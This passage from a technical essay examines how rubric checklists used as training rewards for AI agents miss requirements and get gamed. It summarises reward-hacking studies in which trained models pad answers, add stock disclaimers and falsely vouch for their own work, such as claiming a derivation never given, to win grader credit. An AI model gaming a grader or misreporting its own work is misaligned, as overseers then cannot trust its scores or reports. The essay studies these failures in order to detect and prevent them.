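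Coverage needs a baseline from familiar decisions that the author did not use to write the checklist. If experts list 20 requirements for a new capital investment and the checklist contains 18, the baseline is 0.90. The drop to 0.55 on the unfamiliar decision type is more informative than either figure alone, because matching two lists takes judgment. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two models to match the same machine-written criteria to experts' lists in *From Structure to Validity*, and coverage was 52 percent with one model and 42 percent with the other.

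Weighting the requirements by importance can change the verdict. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give critical, major and minor criteria weights of 5, 3 and 1. With those weights, the same 11 requirements out of 20 can mean very different things:

| Importance | Weight | Experts' list | Checklist P contains | Checklist Q contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
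| Major | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Minor | 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Coverage, unweighted | | | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Coverage, weighted | | | 0.40 | 0.77 |

A developer who requires coverage of at least 0.7 would reject both checklists if the requirements are unweighted, but would accept Q if they are weighted. The capital-investment list resembles P because it omits the buyer's motives, the deadline and other bidders. A checklist can have a high weighted average despite one serious omission, so the developer should also examine each missing critical requirement separately.

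To test a checklist on decisions where a strategic counterparty is new, the developer has to leave out every decision type that has one. If only company sales are left out and wage negotiations stay in, the author will probably still write a criterion about the other party's aims, and the checklist will appear to cover company sales well. A model is a poor author for this test because it has probably read about company sales in its training data.

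*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a procedure that could help find misfit criteria. A model changes exactly one fact in a task, then labels each criterion as unchanged, needing a different target or weight, no longer applicable, or newly applicable. For example, a developer could take an ordinary machine purchase and add that the seller wants an answer within 48 hours. The timetable criterion would then need a different target, as it does in the company sale.

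### Gaps in the experts' own list

Coverage will look too high if the experts overlook the same requirements as the checklist's author. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students who were choosing a summer internship to think for a week about what they wanted from it. The 28 who completed the study then saw a longer list and ticked everything that mattered to them, about 15 objectives on average. They had thought of fewer than half of these themselves, and they rated the ones they had missed almost as important as the others (6.8 compared with 7.4 on a nine-point scale). Experts listing the requirements of someone else's decision may do better, but it would be risky to assume their lists are complete.

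Several experts working separately will find more requirements than one, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many they all missed. Suppose one expert lists 12 requirements, another lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first expert found 6 of the other's 10, or 60 percent. If that expert finds 60 percent of all requirements, there are $12/0.6=20$ in total, but the two lists together contain only 16. The estimate assumes that the experts overlook things independently. People with the same training often overlook the same things, in which case the true total is higher.

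Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, tested ways to help people list their objectives more fully. Among 158 business students, those who received category names listed 12.7 objectives on average, compared with 9.2 for those who received no help. Seeing sample objectives made no significant difference. Challenging people to add more objectives also helped when they were warned that important ones were missing.

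The six elements of decision quality would be natural categories for experts, but if the checklist's author also used them, the experts may reproduce its gaps. Asking for an unaided list first, and then for additions under each element, is safer. In a smaller study by Bond and colleagues, 20 doctoral students followed this order and added an average of 4.5 objectives to an initial 7.25.

The results also help to estimate $p$, the share of decisions that the author did not foresee. If a tenth of the agent's decisions will resemble the company sale, and the checklist does badly on that type, $p$ is at least 0.1 until someone repairs the checklist. Good coverage of an omitted type is weaker evidence about $p$, because the developer already knew that the type existed, and a type nobody has thought of may differ more from the familiar ones. The lowest coverage across several omitted types is therefore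 a better guide than the average, though coverage of an unknown type could be even lower.

### Editing a memo to see whether the score moves

Comparing lists shows what the checklist contains, but not whether those contents affect the score. To check that, the developer takes a memo that experts consider good, changes one thing and grades it again.

The decisive point in memo B is that the deadline is evidence about the buyer. Deleting that passage makes the advice much worse, but the score stays at 0.6 because no criterion depends on it. The developer can then add a page valuing a machine that the company might buy next year, with a discount rate, a sensitivity analysis and sources for the cash flows. This page doesn't help the owner respond to the offer, but a literal grader would tick criteria 3, 5 and 8, raising the score to 0.9.

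Many rubrics probably have the same weakness. In the collections that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* analyzes, 90.2 percent of the weight is on criteria that reward the presence of something and 8.6 percent is on criteria that reward its absence.

The edits need two controls. The first rewords a passage without changing its meaning, to show how much the score moves when the content stays the same. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which applies such edits to clinical answers, rewording moved the score by about one point, as much as deleting the key advice did. The second control deletes something that a criterion clearly requires, such as the name of the person responsible. If the grader still marks that criterion as met, the grader is at fault, not the checklist.

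Graders make such mistakes often. Qian and colleagues took responses that met every expert-written criterion and edited some to violate exactly one. Two models then graded these responses and identified only the violated criterion in just 27 to 37 percent of cases, depending on the model and the method. This measure is strict, since a grader that is right 90 percent of the time on each of 12 criteria would get all 12 right only 28 percent of the time if its errors were independent. But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more basic failure, in which a small, older model often kept its verdict when researchers replaced a response that met the criterion with one that violated it. The developer should therefore grade each version several times and compare the verdicts on individual criteria as well as the totals.

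The developer can use the experts' list to choose the edits. Starting from a memo that meets all 20 requirements, the developer deletes the content that meets one requirement at a time. The checklist contains 11 of these requirements, and deleting the content for any of the 11 should make the memo fail a criterion. If only 7 of those deletions do, the score responds to 7 of the 20 requirements, so effective coverage is 0.35 rather than 0.55.

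When every edit moves the score correctly, the checklist and grader can handle those edits, but they may still fail on points that nobody thought to delete. For example, someone who sees the sale as a valuation problem would delete the cash-flow estimate, see the score fall and conclude that the checklist works.

### Writing a bad memo that earns full marks

The developer can also look for gaps by writing a memo that meets every criterion but still gives bad advice. With one added sentence on risk and return, Memo A would meet every criterion, but its advice would still be bad because it ignores the buyer's motives.

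Each defect found this way becomes a new criterion, which should address the defect without dictating the answer. The criterion "Asks for an extension" would penalize an owner who has good reasons to sign quickly, so a better one is "Explains what the other party's terms suggest about its aims." When Tkachenko and colleagues had a model derive criteria by comparing responses with one expert's answer, the model tended to treat that expert's particular choices as requirements.

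Two systems published in October 2026 automate the search. In RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe, one model plays most of the roles:

1. An attacker writes a response that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and says what is wrong with it.
2. A separate grader model checks that the response earns full marks.
3. A quality judge, who sees neither the criteria nor the scores, decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm.
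4. A repairer makes the smallest change to the rubric that would detect the defect.
5. The system keeps the change if the bad response now fails a criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine sets, rubrics that a model wrote directly picked the better response 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the best competing method and 77.1 percent for RubricArmor. Accuracy was 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and 72.8 percent when it wrote responses without deliberate defects and no judge confirmed a flaw. These results support writing out the whole bad memo instead of just asking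 what the checklist might lack.

The rubrics barely grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average in one benchmark, so the improvement did not come from longer rubrics. The improvement ranged from 0.9 to 11.5 points across five models on that benchmark. When Yang and colleagues used the rubrics as rewards for three small models, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

Rubricon, the system by Tkachenko and colleagues, starts with sample responses from a stronger and a weaker model. It writes five draft rubrics and keeps the one that best separates the two groups. For each criterion $c$, the measure is the difference in pass rates:

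$$e(c)=\text{pass rate of stronger model}-\text{pass rate of weaker model}$$

Rubricon then adds criteria from the unused drafts and from any task requirements the rubric lacks. Next, it runs two probes. In the negative probe, a model writes deliberately poor responses. In the completeness probe, the model tries to write a response that meets every criterion. A reviewer who sees only the task and the response lists the defects or omissions, and Rubricon adds criteria for any that the rubric does not yet cover. Finally, it removes criteria with $e(c)$ below −0.10 and those that a weak or evasive response could satisfy.

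Tkachenko and colleagues measured how closely each rubric's ranking of eight responses matched the ranking from an expert-written rubric, averaged over four benchmarks:

| Stage | Rank correlation | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Additions from other drafts and the task | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Negative probe | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Completeness probe | 0.395 | 31.0 |
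| Removal of poor criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After a second round | 0.428 | 32.3 |

The best competing method reached 0.393. The probes and removals produced all of the first-round improvement. Combining all five drafts reached 0.402, almost as good as one round, but used 103 criteria per rubric.

New criteria can also do harm. On one question about a severe peanut allergy, adding criteria lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.42, and removing criteria then raised it to 0.93. One example with eight responses is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to repeat the other tests after every repair. A model trained with Rubricon's rubrics as the reward scored 0.739 on new health questions, compared with 0.708 for one trained with the best competitor's rubrics.

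Neither group tested agents' decisions. The closest match is Rubricon's set of finance and law questions, where the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52 over two rounds. The comparison is with another rubric, written by experts, so a requirement missing from both would not affect the result.

RubricArmor has a similar limitation, because the same model writes the rubric, attacks it and judges the defects. A model that does not understand exclusivity would leave it out of the rubric and miss the problem in a bad memo. Using a different model or an experienced negotiator as the attacker is likely to help more than adding rounds.

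The count of successful attacks also depends on who decides that a response is bad. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks that demand a conclusion the evidence cannot support. One task asked for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, which the supplied evidence did not give. A machine-written rubric gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0 percent, on the grounds that no prevention trials existed. A response with that number scored 100, while an honest one that declined to give a probability scored 36.

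Qin and colleagues then had three models judge whether 45 attacks, one per rubric, broke the rules for an honest answer. The models judged the same responses and scores, but the share of attacks counted as successful was 33, 76 or 67 percent, depending on the judge. The most lenient model flagged 15 attacks, and the other two flagged all of those as well. All three worked from the same answer key, so their agreement does not show that the key was right. A developer who reports that few attacks succeeded should say who judged them, and have experts check a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged attacks.

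### Comparing the checklist's ranking with experts' ranking

Experts may recognize strengths that they did not list. They therefore also rank memos about the omitted decision type without seeing the checklist, and the developer compares their ranking with the checklist scores. A mismatch can result from wrong weights as well as missing criteria.

The experts should not know how the decisions turned out, because that would reintroduce outcome bias. Some of the memos should be polished but bad, such as those from the editing and full-marks tests, because an agent in training may learn to write that kind of memo. If a model replaces the experts, the order of the memos can affect its choice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* deals with this by showing the model each pair in both orders and counting a preference only if it stays the same.

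A simple measure is the share of pairs in which the checklist and the experts prefer the same memo, with half credit when the checklist scores both memos equally. Suppose they agree on 24 of 30 separate pairs, or 80 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 63 to 90 percent, so 30 pairs are too few to tell a good checklist from a mediocre one. The developer also needs to know how often experts agree with each other. If two experts agree on only 80 percent of pairs, a checklist that agrees with either expert on 80 percent is doing about as well as can be expected.

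High agreement means the checklist reproduces these experts' preferences on these memos. If the experts all specialize in valuation, they may prefer memo A for the same reasons as the checklist's author. The panel should therefore include someone with experience on the buyer's side, such as an adviser who has helped buyers set short deadlines.

Once the developer has used the company sale to repair the checklist, the sale no longer counts as an omitted type. The checklist's coverage of it will be close to 1 simply because the new criteria came from the experts' list. A developer with six decision types should keep at least one out of all the writing and repairs, then run the tests on it once, just before training begins.

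## Signs of missing criteria while an agent is being trained

A gap in the checklist that these tests miss is hard to notice during training. The training score measures only what is on the checklist, so it can rise steadily while the advice gets worse. Developers have to look for indirect signs, most of which have other possible causes, such as a careless grader.

### How training suppresses the better memo

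Suppose an agent writes four memos about the offer to buy the company. Three are like memo A, which values the company and takes the buyer's terms as given. The fourth is like memo B, which asks why the buyer is in such a hurry. The ten-item checklist for capital investments gives each copy of memo A 0.9 and memo B 0.6. GRPO compares each score with the rest of the group:

$$\text{mean}=\frac{3(0.9)+0.6}{4}=0.825\qquad\text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{\frac{3(0.075)^2+(0.225)^2}{4}}\approx 0.130$$

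$$\text{advantage of A}=\frac{0.9-0.825}{0.130}\approx+0.58\qquad\text{advantage of B}=\frac{0.6-0.825}{0.130}\approx-1.73$$

Training therefore makes memos like A more likely and memos like B less likely. No criterion penalizes memo B's point about the deadline, but the advantage applies to the whole memo, so the agent learns to avoid that point too.

The size of the difference in scores doesn't affect the advantages. If finer weights put memo B at 0.89, the advantages would still be +0.58 and −1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

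Adding the three criteria about the buyer and deleting criterion 7 changes the scores to 0.67 for memo A and 0.75 for memo B. The advantages become −0.58 and +1.73, and training favors the better memo. Adding the three criteria but keeping criterion 7 leaves both memos at 9 out of 13, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Vague criteria have the same effect if the grader passes all four memos on every item.

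The suppression also makes later repairs harder. If a quarter of the agent's memos are like B, 68 percent of groups of four contain at least one. If training reduces that share to 1 percent, only 4 percent of groups do, so training with a repaired checklist rarely has a good memo to reinforce. *RuACT* (2026) found a comparable problem with medical questions. When none of a model's first eight responses met a criterion, 64 further attempts produced one that did in only 21 percent of cases. Yet the model was usually able to meet such criteria, since stating the criterion in the prompt raised the pass rate from 1 to 91 percent on a sample of them.

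### Separating grader error from missing criteria

A score can rise without any improvement in quality, either because the grader credits criteria that the responses don't meet or because the responses meet criteria that leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, describes an experiment designed to tell these causes apart. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, using a weak grader in one run and a strong grader in another for each field. The weak grader agreed with a panel of three more capable models on 83 percent of verdicts in medicine and 76 percent in science, and the strong grader agreed on 92 percent in both.

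To measure grader error, the researchers kept the same rubric and changed the grader. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

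The graders made three kinds of mistakes, each about a third of the total. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole, inferred something the response never stated, or accepted a related point instead of the exact one. In the company sale, such a grader might mark "Explains what the other party's terms suggest about its aims" as met when a memo only mentions the deadline. The agent would then learn little about the buyer, even though the right criterion was on the list.

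Mahmoud and colleagues looked for missing criteria by having the same panel judge responses with and without the rubric. They compared the untrained model with the one trained on medical questions by the strong grader. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the judges saw only the question and both responses, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. Grader error is unlikely to explain this reversal, because the same three models made both judgments.

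The rubric-free judges also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Grader error added to the damage. With the weak grader, overall quality fell more than twice as far in medicine and about five times as far in science. A better grader is therefore worth using, but it solves only part of the problem.

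### Why the responses got worse

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics listed what to include but little of what to avoid. Criteria for including something carried most of the scoring weight, and the share of them that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent during training, while the share met for criteria about avoiding faults fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest rise, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was for criteria on safety disclaimers, which a model can often supply with a stock sentence. Responses nearly tripled in length, and longer ones contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall.

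They describe this evidence as correlational because it shows that these changes happened together but not what caused them. They also trained only once in each setup, so chance differences between runs could affect the size of the results.

Another reason for caution is that the rubric-free judges were told to score conciseness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. So they did have criteria, including a warning against the style that training had produced. This doesn't make their verdict wrong, but judges with other instructions might have preferred the untrained model less often.

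Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested the explanation directly by changing the reward. They used the same untrained model and the same collection of medical rubrics, and had one strong model make the rubric-free comparisons:

| Reward used in training | Preferred to the untrained model | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric score | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added: everything is necessary, everything is correct | 4.3% | 8,457 |
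| More weight on criteria about avoiding faults | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New criteria added throughout training | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Rubric score combined with the share of sentences that are necessary and correct | 68.0% | 3,533 |

In the last row, adding the penalty reversed the preference, which is good evidence that its absence causes harm. But listing the penalty as two more criteria had almost no effect. A likely reason is that two items have little influence in a rubric with dozens, and a single yes-or-no verdict on a long response barely reflects how much of it is padding. When a grader judged the same two requirements sentence by sentence, without the more elaborate method in the last row, the figure was 44.0 percent.

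These figures depend heavily on the judge's instructions. When Ryu and colleagues changed the prompt, the figure for one variant rose from 14.3 to 65.2 percent. They did not repeat the test for the standard rubric score, so its 3.1 percent may also be specific to the first prompt.

For decisions, the most successful reward in the table has a serious drawback, because it counts a sentence as necessary only if it contributes to a criterion on the rubric. Memo B's sentences about the deadline match no criterion on the capital-investment checklist, so they would count as padding and lower the memo's reward further. A developer should fill the known gaps in the checklist before adding a penalty for padding. Otherwise, the penalty may train the agent to leave out the passages that the checklist failed to reward.

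### What the self-internalization gap can reveal

Consulting three strong models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also devised the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader. It compares how the model writes with and without the rubric in front of it:

1. The developer puts the rubric in the model's instructions and has it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
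2. The model calculates how probable each of those responses is with the rubric in its instructions, as an average log-probability per token, $\ell^{\text{cond}}$.
3. It calculates the same figure without the rubric, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$.
4. The gap is the average difference over all responses:

$$\Delta=\text{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}-\ell^{\text{cond}}\right)$$

The gap $\Delta$ is normally negative, because a response written with the rubric is less probable without it. As training brings $\Delta$ closer to zero, the model's responses without the rubric become more like those it writes with the rubric.

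In all four training runs, the gap followed the panel's rubric score closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stopped improving partway through training, about when the panel's score peaked. The weak grader's own score kept rising almost to the end. A developer watching the gap would have known to stop earlier.

This works for grader error because the calculation doesn't use the training grader. If the agent learns phrases that merely fool the grader, its output doesn't get closer to what it would write when asked to meet the criteria.

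An omission is different because the instructions contain the same incomplete rubric. An agent that reads the capital-investment checklist before advising the owner will probably write something like memo A. As training makes memo A its usual answer, the gap closes and training appears to be going well. In the experiment, the gap with the strong grader kept closing until the end of training, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model in both fields. The high correlations don't contradict this, because the panel's score was based on the same rubric.

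A developer could adapt the measure by calculating it twice, once with the checklist in the instructions and once with the experts' list of requirements for a held-out decision type. If the gap closes for the checklist but widens for the experts' list, training is probably moving the agent away from a requirement the checklist lacks. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this version. It would also work only if the agent can follow the experts' requirements when given them. Otherwise, its responses would be a poor standard of comparison.

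### Why dropping criteria at random doesn't fill gaps

An agent can also exploit a rubric because the rubric stays the same. If "well organized" earns a point at every step, the agent may learn to open every response with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. To prevent this, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a new random share of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only some of the time.

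They trained models on medical and science rubrics and tested them on questions from other collections. A weak grader supplied the reward, and a stronger judge graded the tests. The figures below are for the largest model, averaged over the later part of training:

| | Medicine, all criteria | Medicine, about half dropped | Science, all criteria | Science, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
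| Score from the stronger judge | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Criteria the weak grader credited wrongly, according to the stronger judge | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

The best score during training was about the same with and without dropout, so the main benefit was a slower decline afterward. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Nearly all results come from a single training run for each setup.

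None of this adds a missing criterion. Every random selection comes from the existing list, so a requirement that isn't on the list never earns credit. The ten-item checklist shows how little changes for the two memos. There are 252 ways to keep five of its ten criteria:

| Result | Selections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Memo A scores higher | 206 | 82% |
| The memos tie | 41 | 16% |
| Memo B scores higher | 5 | 2% |

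Memo B wins five selections because it states the trade-off between risk and return, and its point about the buyer's deadline contributes nothing to those wins.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further. This could help with the checklist's excessive weight on valuation. If criteria 3, 5, 7 and 8 formed one group, dropping the group would put memo B ahead, with 6 out of 6 against memo A's 5 out of 6. But adding one sentence on risk and return to memo A could bring it level, as it could when criterion 6 had a higher weight.

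Dropout may even be risky for a short checklist. In medicine, the benefit disappeared when the researchers dropped about 60 percent of the criteria, probably because the rest no longer covered everything that mattered. Their medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, so around 12 remained, which is still more than the five left after dropping half of a ten-item checklist.

### What else can cause the signs

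Some grader biases can raise the score while quality falls, even if the rubric is sound. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a grader, for example by awarding a bonus to responses that praised themselves. In six of eight setups, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Less obvious differences between graders also matter. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five different graders, and the choice of grader alone substantially changed the results.

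Rubric-free judges can also disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2 percent of comparisons on science questions, while another preferred it in 90.3 percent. The paper also attributes part of the harm in medicine to adding up the criteria, so a reversal does not always mean a criterion is missing. A developer should use at least two judges and have experts look at a sample.

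Responses often tie on individual criteria. *RuACT* found that all of a model's responses to a prompt failed a given criterion in 25 percent of cases and all passed it in 36 percent. In either case, the criterion has no effect on which response GRPO reinforces, whatever its weight. Whole scores tie less often. On medical and science questions, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that about 6 percent of pairs tied in one field and 21 percent in the other. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that when every response to a prompt has the same score, it is usually because they all meet every criterion. The agent may have improved beyond what the checklist tests, or the criteria may be too coarse. In *RuACT*, a judge using a finer scale found differences in quality on 71 percent of the criteria that every response had passed.

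Boilerplate analysis consists of stock sentences that would fit almost any decision, such as "We carefully considered the other party's incentives." *MetaRubric* points out that if a grader accepts such sentences, a response that omits the required action can score as well as one that takes it, or better. Earlier training can make the problem worse. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate responses that another model had written to score well on the rubric, then trained it on the rubric score. By the end, 75.2 percent of its responses to science questions mentioned the rubric or vouched for their own quality. One response claimed to contain a full derivation, gave none, and received full marks. When the same grader reassessed these responses with instructions not to credit bare claims, the model's average score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404. When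 the model learned from a teacher's feedback on its own writing instead of imitating those responses, only 1.7 percent of its responses did this. The rubrics and the grader were the same, so missing criteria cannot be the whole explanation.

Longer memos are also an ambiguous sign, since an unfamiliar decision may need more explanation. Limiting their length does not supply the missing criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a length limit made medical responses 42 percent shorter but barely improved how well they met physician-written criteria held out of training.

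Scores on those held-out criteria, such as whether a response clearly tells someone to seek emergency care, are the closest evidence here of decision quality. During training, the model's score on the kind of criteria it trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' held-out criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training and checked along the way, most of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps. A developer should test held-out decision types early and often, and save one type for the final test.

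Poor results on a held-out decision type can also mean that the decisions are hard. In that case, the untrained model is likely to struggle too, and stating the experts' requirements in the prompt may not help. If the agent meets the requirements when the prompt states them, it has the ability to do so, and the reward probably failed to encourage that behavior.

| Sign | Explanations other than a missing criterion | Check that separates them |
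|---|---|---|
| The score rises, but rubric-free judges increasingly prefer the untrained model | Grader error; the judges' instructions; the way the score combines criteria | Regrade with a stronger grader and the same checklist. If the rise disappears, the grader is at fault. If it remains, ask experts what the worse memos lack and whether any criterion covers it. If one does, examine how the score combines criteria. |
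| Many memos have the same score | The memos are equally good; the agent has mastered the checklist; the criteria are too coarse | Have experts compare tied memos. If they see a difference that an existing criterion should reflect, make that criterion more precise. If no criterion concerns it, there is a gap. |
| The analysis is boilerplate | The grader accepts bare claims; the agent copied the style in earlier training | Regrade, requiring a quotation of supporting evidence for each point. If the credit disappears, the grader is at fault. If it remains, the criteria ask for too little. |
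| Memos get longer | The decision needs more explanation; the grader favors length | Remove passages that experts consider useless and regrade with a strict grader. If the score falls, the criteria reward padding. If it falls only with the training grader, that grader favors length. |
| Results are poor on held-out decision types | The decisions are harder; the agent lacks the knowledge | Test the untrained model on the same decisions, then state the experts' requirements in the prompt. A gap is likely if the trained agent does worse than the untrained one but meets the requirements when told. |

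## Identifying the type of decision before grading it

The repaired checklist, with its three criteria about the buyer, ranks memo B above memo A, but this helps only if the grader knows to use it for this offer instead of the original checklist. The agent has to make a similar judgment earlier, when it decides whether the owner needs a valuation or negotiation advice. Every checklist for a particular decision type depends on both judgments.

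### When the agent or the grader gets the type wrong

The two memos show what each combination does to the score:

| | Grader uses the repaired checklist | Grader uses the capital-investment checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees a negotiation (memo B) | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Agent sees a valuation (memo A) | 0.67 | 0.90 |

If only the agent misidentifies the type of decision, its memo scores below the better one and training can correct the mistake. If only the grader misidentifies it, training suppresses the better memo. If both do, the agent's memo scores 0.90 and nobody has a reason to review it.

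The agent and the grader are most likely to both misidentify the decision type when they are the same model. Suppose each identifies the type correctly 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 9 percent of cases, and they disagree in 42 percent, which the developer can investigate. If they make the same mistakes, both are wrong in 30 percent of cases and they never disagree.

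The grader should choose the checklist from the case file, before reading any memo. GRPO compares all the memos written for one prompt, so they all need the same checklist. A grader that chose the checklist from each memo would treat memo A as a valuation and give it 0.90, then treat memo B as a negotiation and give it 0.75. Memo A would rank higher even though the scores aren't comparable, despite each checklist matching its memo.

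GRPO also affects how accurate the grader has to be. In the earlier group of three copies of memo A and one of memo B, memo B's advantage is +1.73 with the repaired checklist and −1.73 with the original. Over many similar offers, training favors memo B as long as the grader chooses correctly more than half the time. But at 60 percent accuracy, the average advantage is only 0.35, because the updates from wrong choices cancel most of the updates from correct ones.

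### Testing agents without telling them the problem

The most direct evidence on agents' judgment comes from KWBench, which Maloo released in April 2026. It has 223 professional tasks, 185 of them from real incidents and the rest from existing benchmarks. Each task asks for a piece of work without naming the type of problem, and most include files such as contracts, emails or financial data. Maloo also removed hints from the files, such as a comment in one contract summary that some terms were "surprisingly loose". Every model can run code, so weak arithmetic is unlikely to explain failures.

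The tasks draw on six patterns from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others do:

| Pattern | Example | What models tend to do | What they overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaling | A job candidate claims to have a rival offer of $210,000 | Raise the offer to the limit of $195,000 | The claim costs nothing to make, and the file gives reasons to doubt it |
| Principal and agent | Lawyers recommend an $80,000 audit before a launch | Defer to the lawyers | Nobody blames lawyers for too much caution, and they also offered a waiver |
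| Mechanism design | Sales staff still fill in forms badly after three attempted fixes | Suggest simpler forms or more training | Commission rewards speed, not accurate forms |
| Coalitions | Investors propose candidates for the deciding seat on a board | Compare the candidates' qualifications | How each candidate would vote |
| Strategic interdependence | A football team is certain to be relegated before its last match | Treat the match as irrelevant | Its result could change which other team survives |
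| Strategic omission | A sales deal has six enthusiastic contacts at the customer | Plan the next steps | None of the contacts works in procurement, legal or security |

Each task has five mandatory criteria and ten others for depth and polish, and a response that misses any mandatory criterion scores zero. The mandatory criteria mostly target mistakes that Maloo predicted before testing the models.

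Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 16 models, met all the mandatory criteria on 27.9 percent of tasks. GPT-5.4 came second with 21.1 percent, and the average for the top eight was 17.8 percent. These April 2026 figures come from each model's best run out of three. There were 107 tasks that no model passed.

Responses that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria. In one task, a manager needs goals for a senior engineer's performance improvement plan. The engineer once sued a former employer for wrongful termination. All 16 models wrote an ordinary improvement plan, with goals such as participating constructively in code reviews. Maloo thinks the plan will be evidence in a likely lawsuit. If a goal depends on colleagues, the engineer can say that those colleagues refused to cooperate. Maloo estimates that such plans would have scored 40 to 60 percent if missing a mandatory criterion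 did not reduce the score to zero.

### How much of the failure is misidentification

A low pass rate doesn't show how often a model misread the situation. A model with an independent 77.5 percent chance of meeting each of the five mandatory criteria would pass only 28 percent of tasks. Some of these criteria also concern what to do after recognizing the problem. In a task about a short seller, an investor who profits if the company's shares fall, the response has to propose that the company buy back its own shares. A model could understand the short seller's strategy but score zero because it recommended a different response.

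The results by category better support Maloo's interpretation. The reported rates are 25 percent for tasks with an adversarial counterparty and zero for mechanism design, compared with 67 percent for financial analysis and 75 percent for research and technical work. These figures are too high to be average pass rates, and are probably the share of tasks that at least one of the top eight models passed. The strategic tasks were clearly harder, though stricter criteria could be part of the reason.

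Maloo also says that the models explain the relevant concepts correctly when asked directly, but did not report measuring this or repeat the tasks with a hint. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a later paper, measured a similar gap. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognized mental states 99.4 percent of the time but had only 27.5 percent accuracy on questions that required applying this understanding to behavior and judgment. On another benchmark, the gap was at most 8.5 percentage points for any model. Being able to explain a concept is therefore weak evidence that an agent will use it, but the gap varies too much to assume that it was large for KWBench's models.

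The criteria also depend on one person's reading of each situation. In the improvement-plan task, a response earns credit for stating that the plan's purpose is to build a legal record and that nobody expects the engineer to improve. If a manager put that in writing, it could help the engineer win a lawsuit. Practitioners reviewed the tasks for realism, but no human professionals attempted them, so nobody knows how many would pass.

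The six patterns also come from established theory, and Maloo labeled each task before consulting practitioners. KWBench therefore tests whether models recognize patterns that its author already knew. It can't show how models handle a decision type that nobody has described, and its mandatory criteria may miss a mistake that Maloo didn't predict.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in KWBench are now several releases old, and later tests use different tasks. *DAYJOB* (2026), an evaluation by Surge AI, which sells training data, includes 50 tax assignments in which clients may not know what to ask. In October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with a pass rate of 10.8 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6 percent. To pass, an attempt must meet at least 95 percent of the criteria, including those for calculations and completeness, so these rates are a poor measure of recognition alone.

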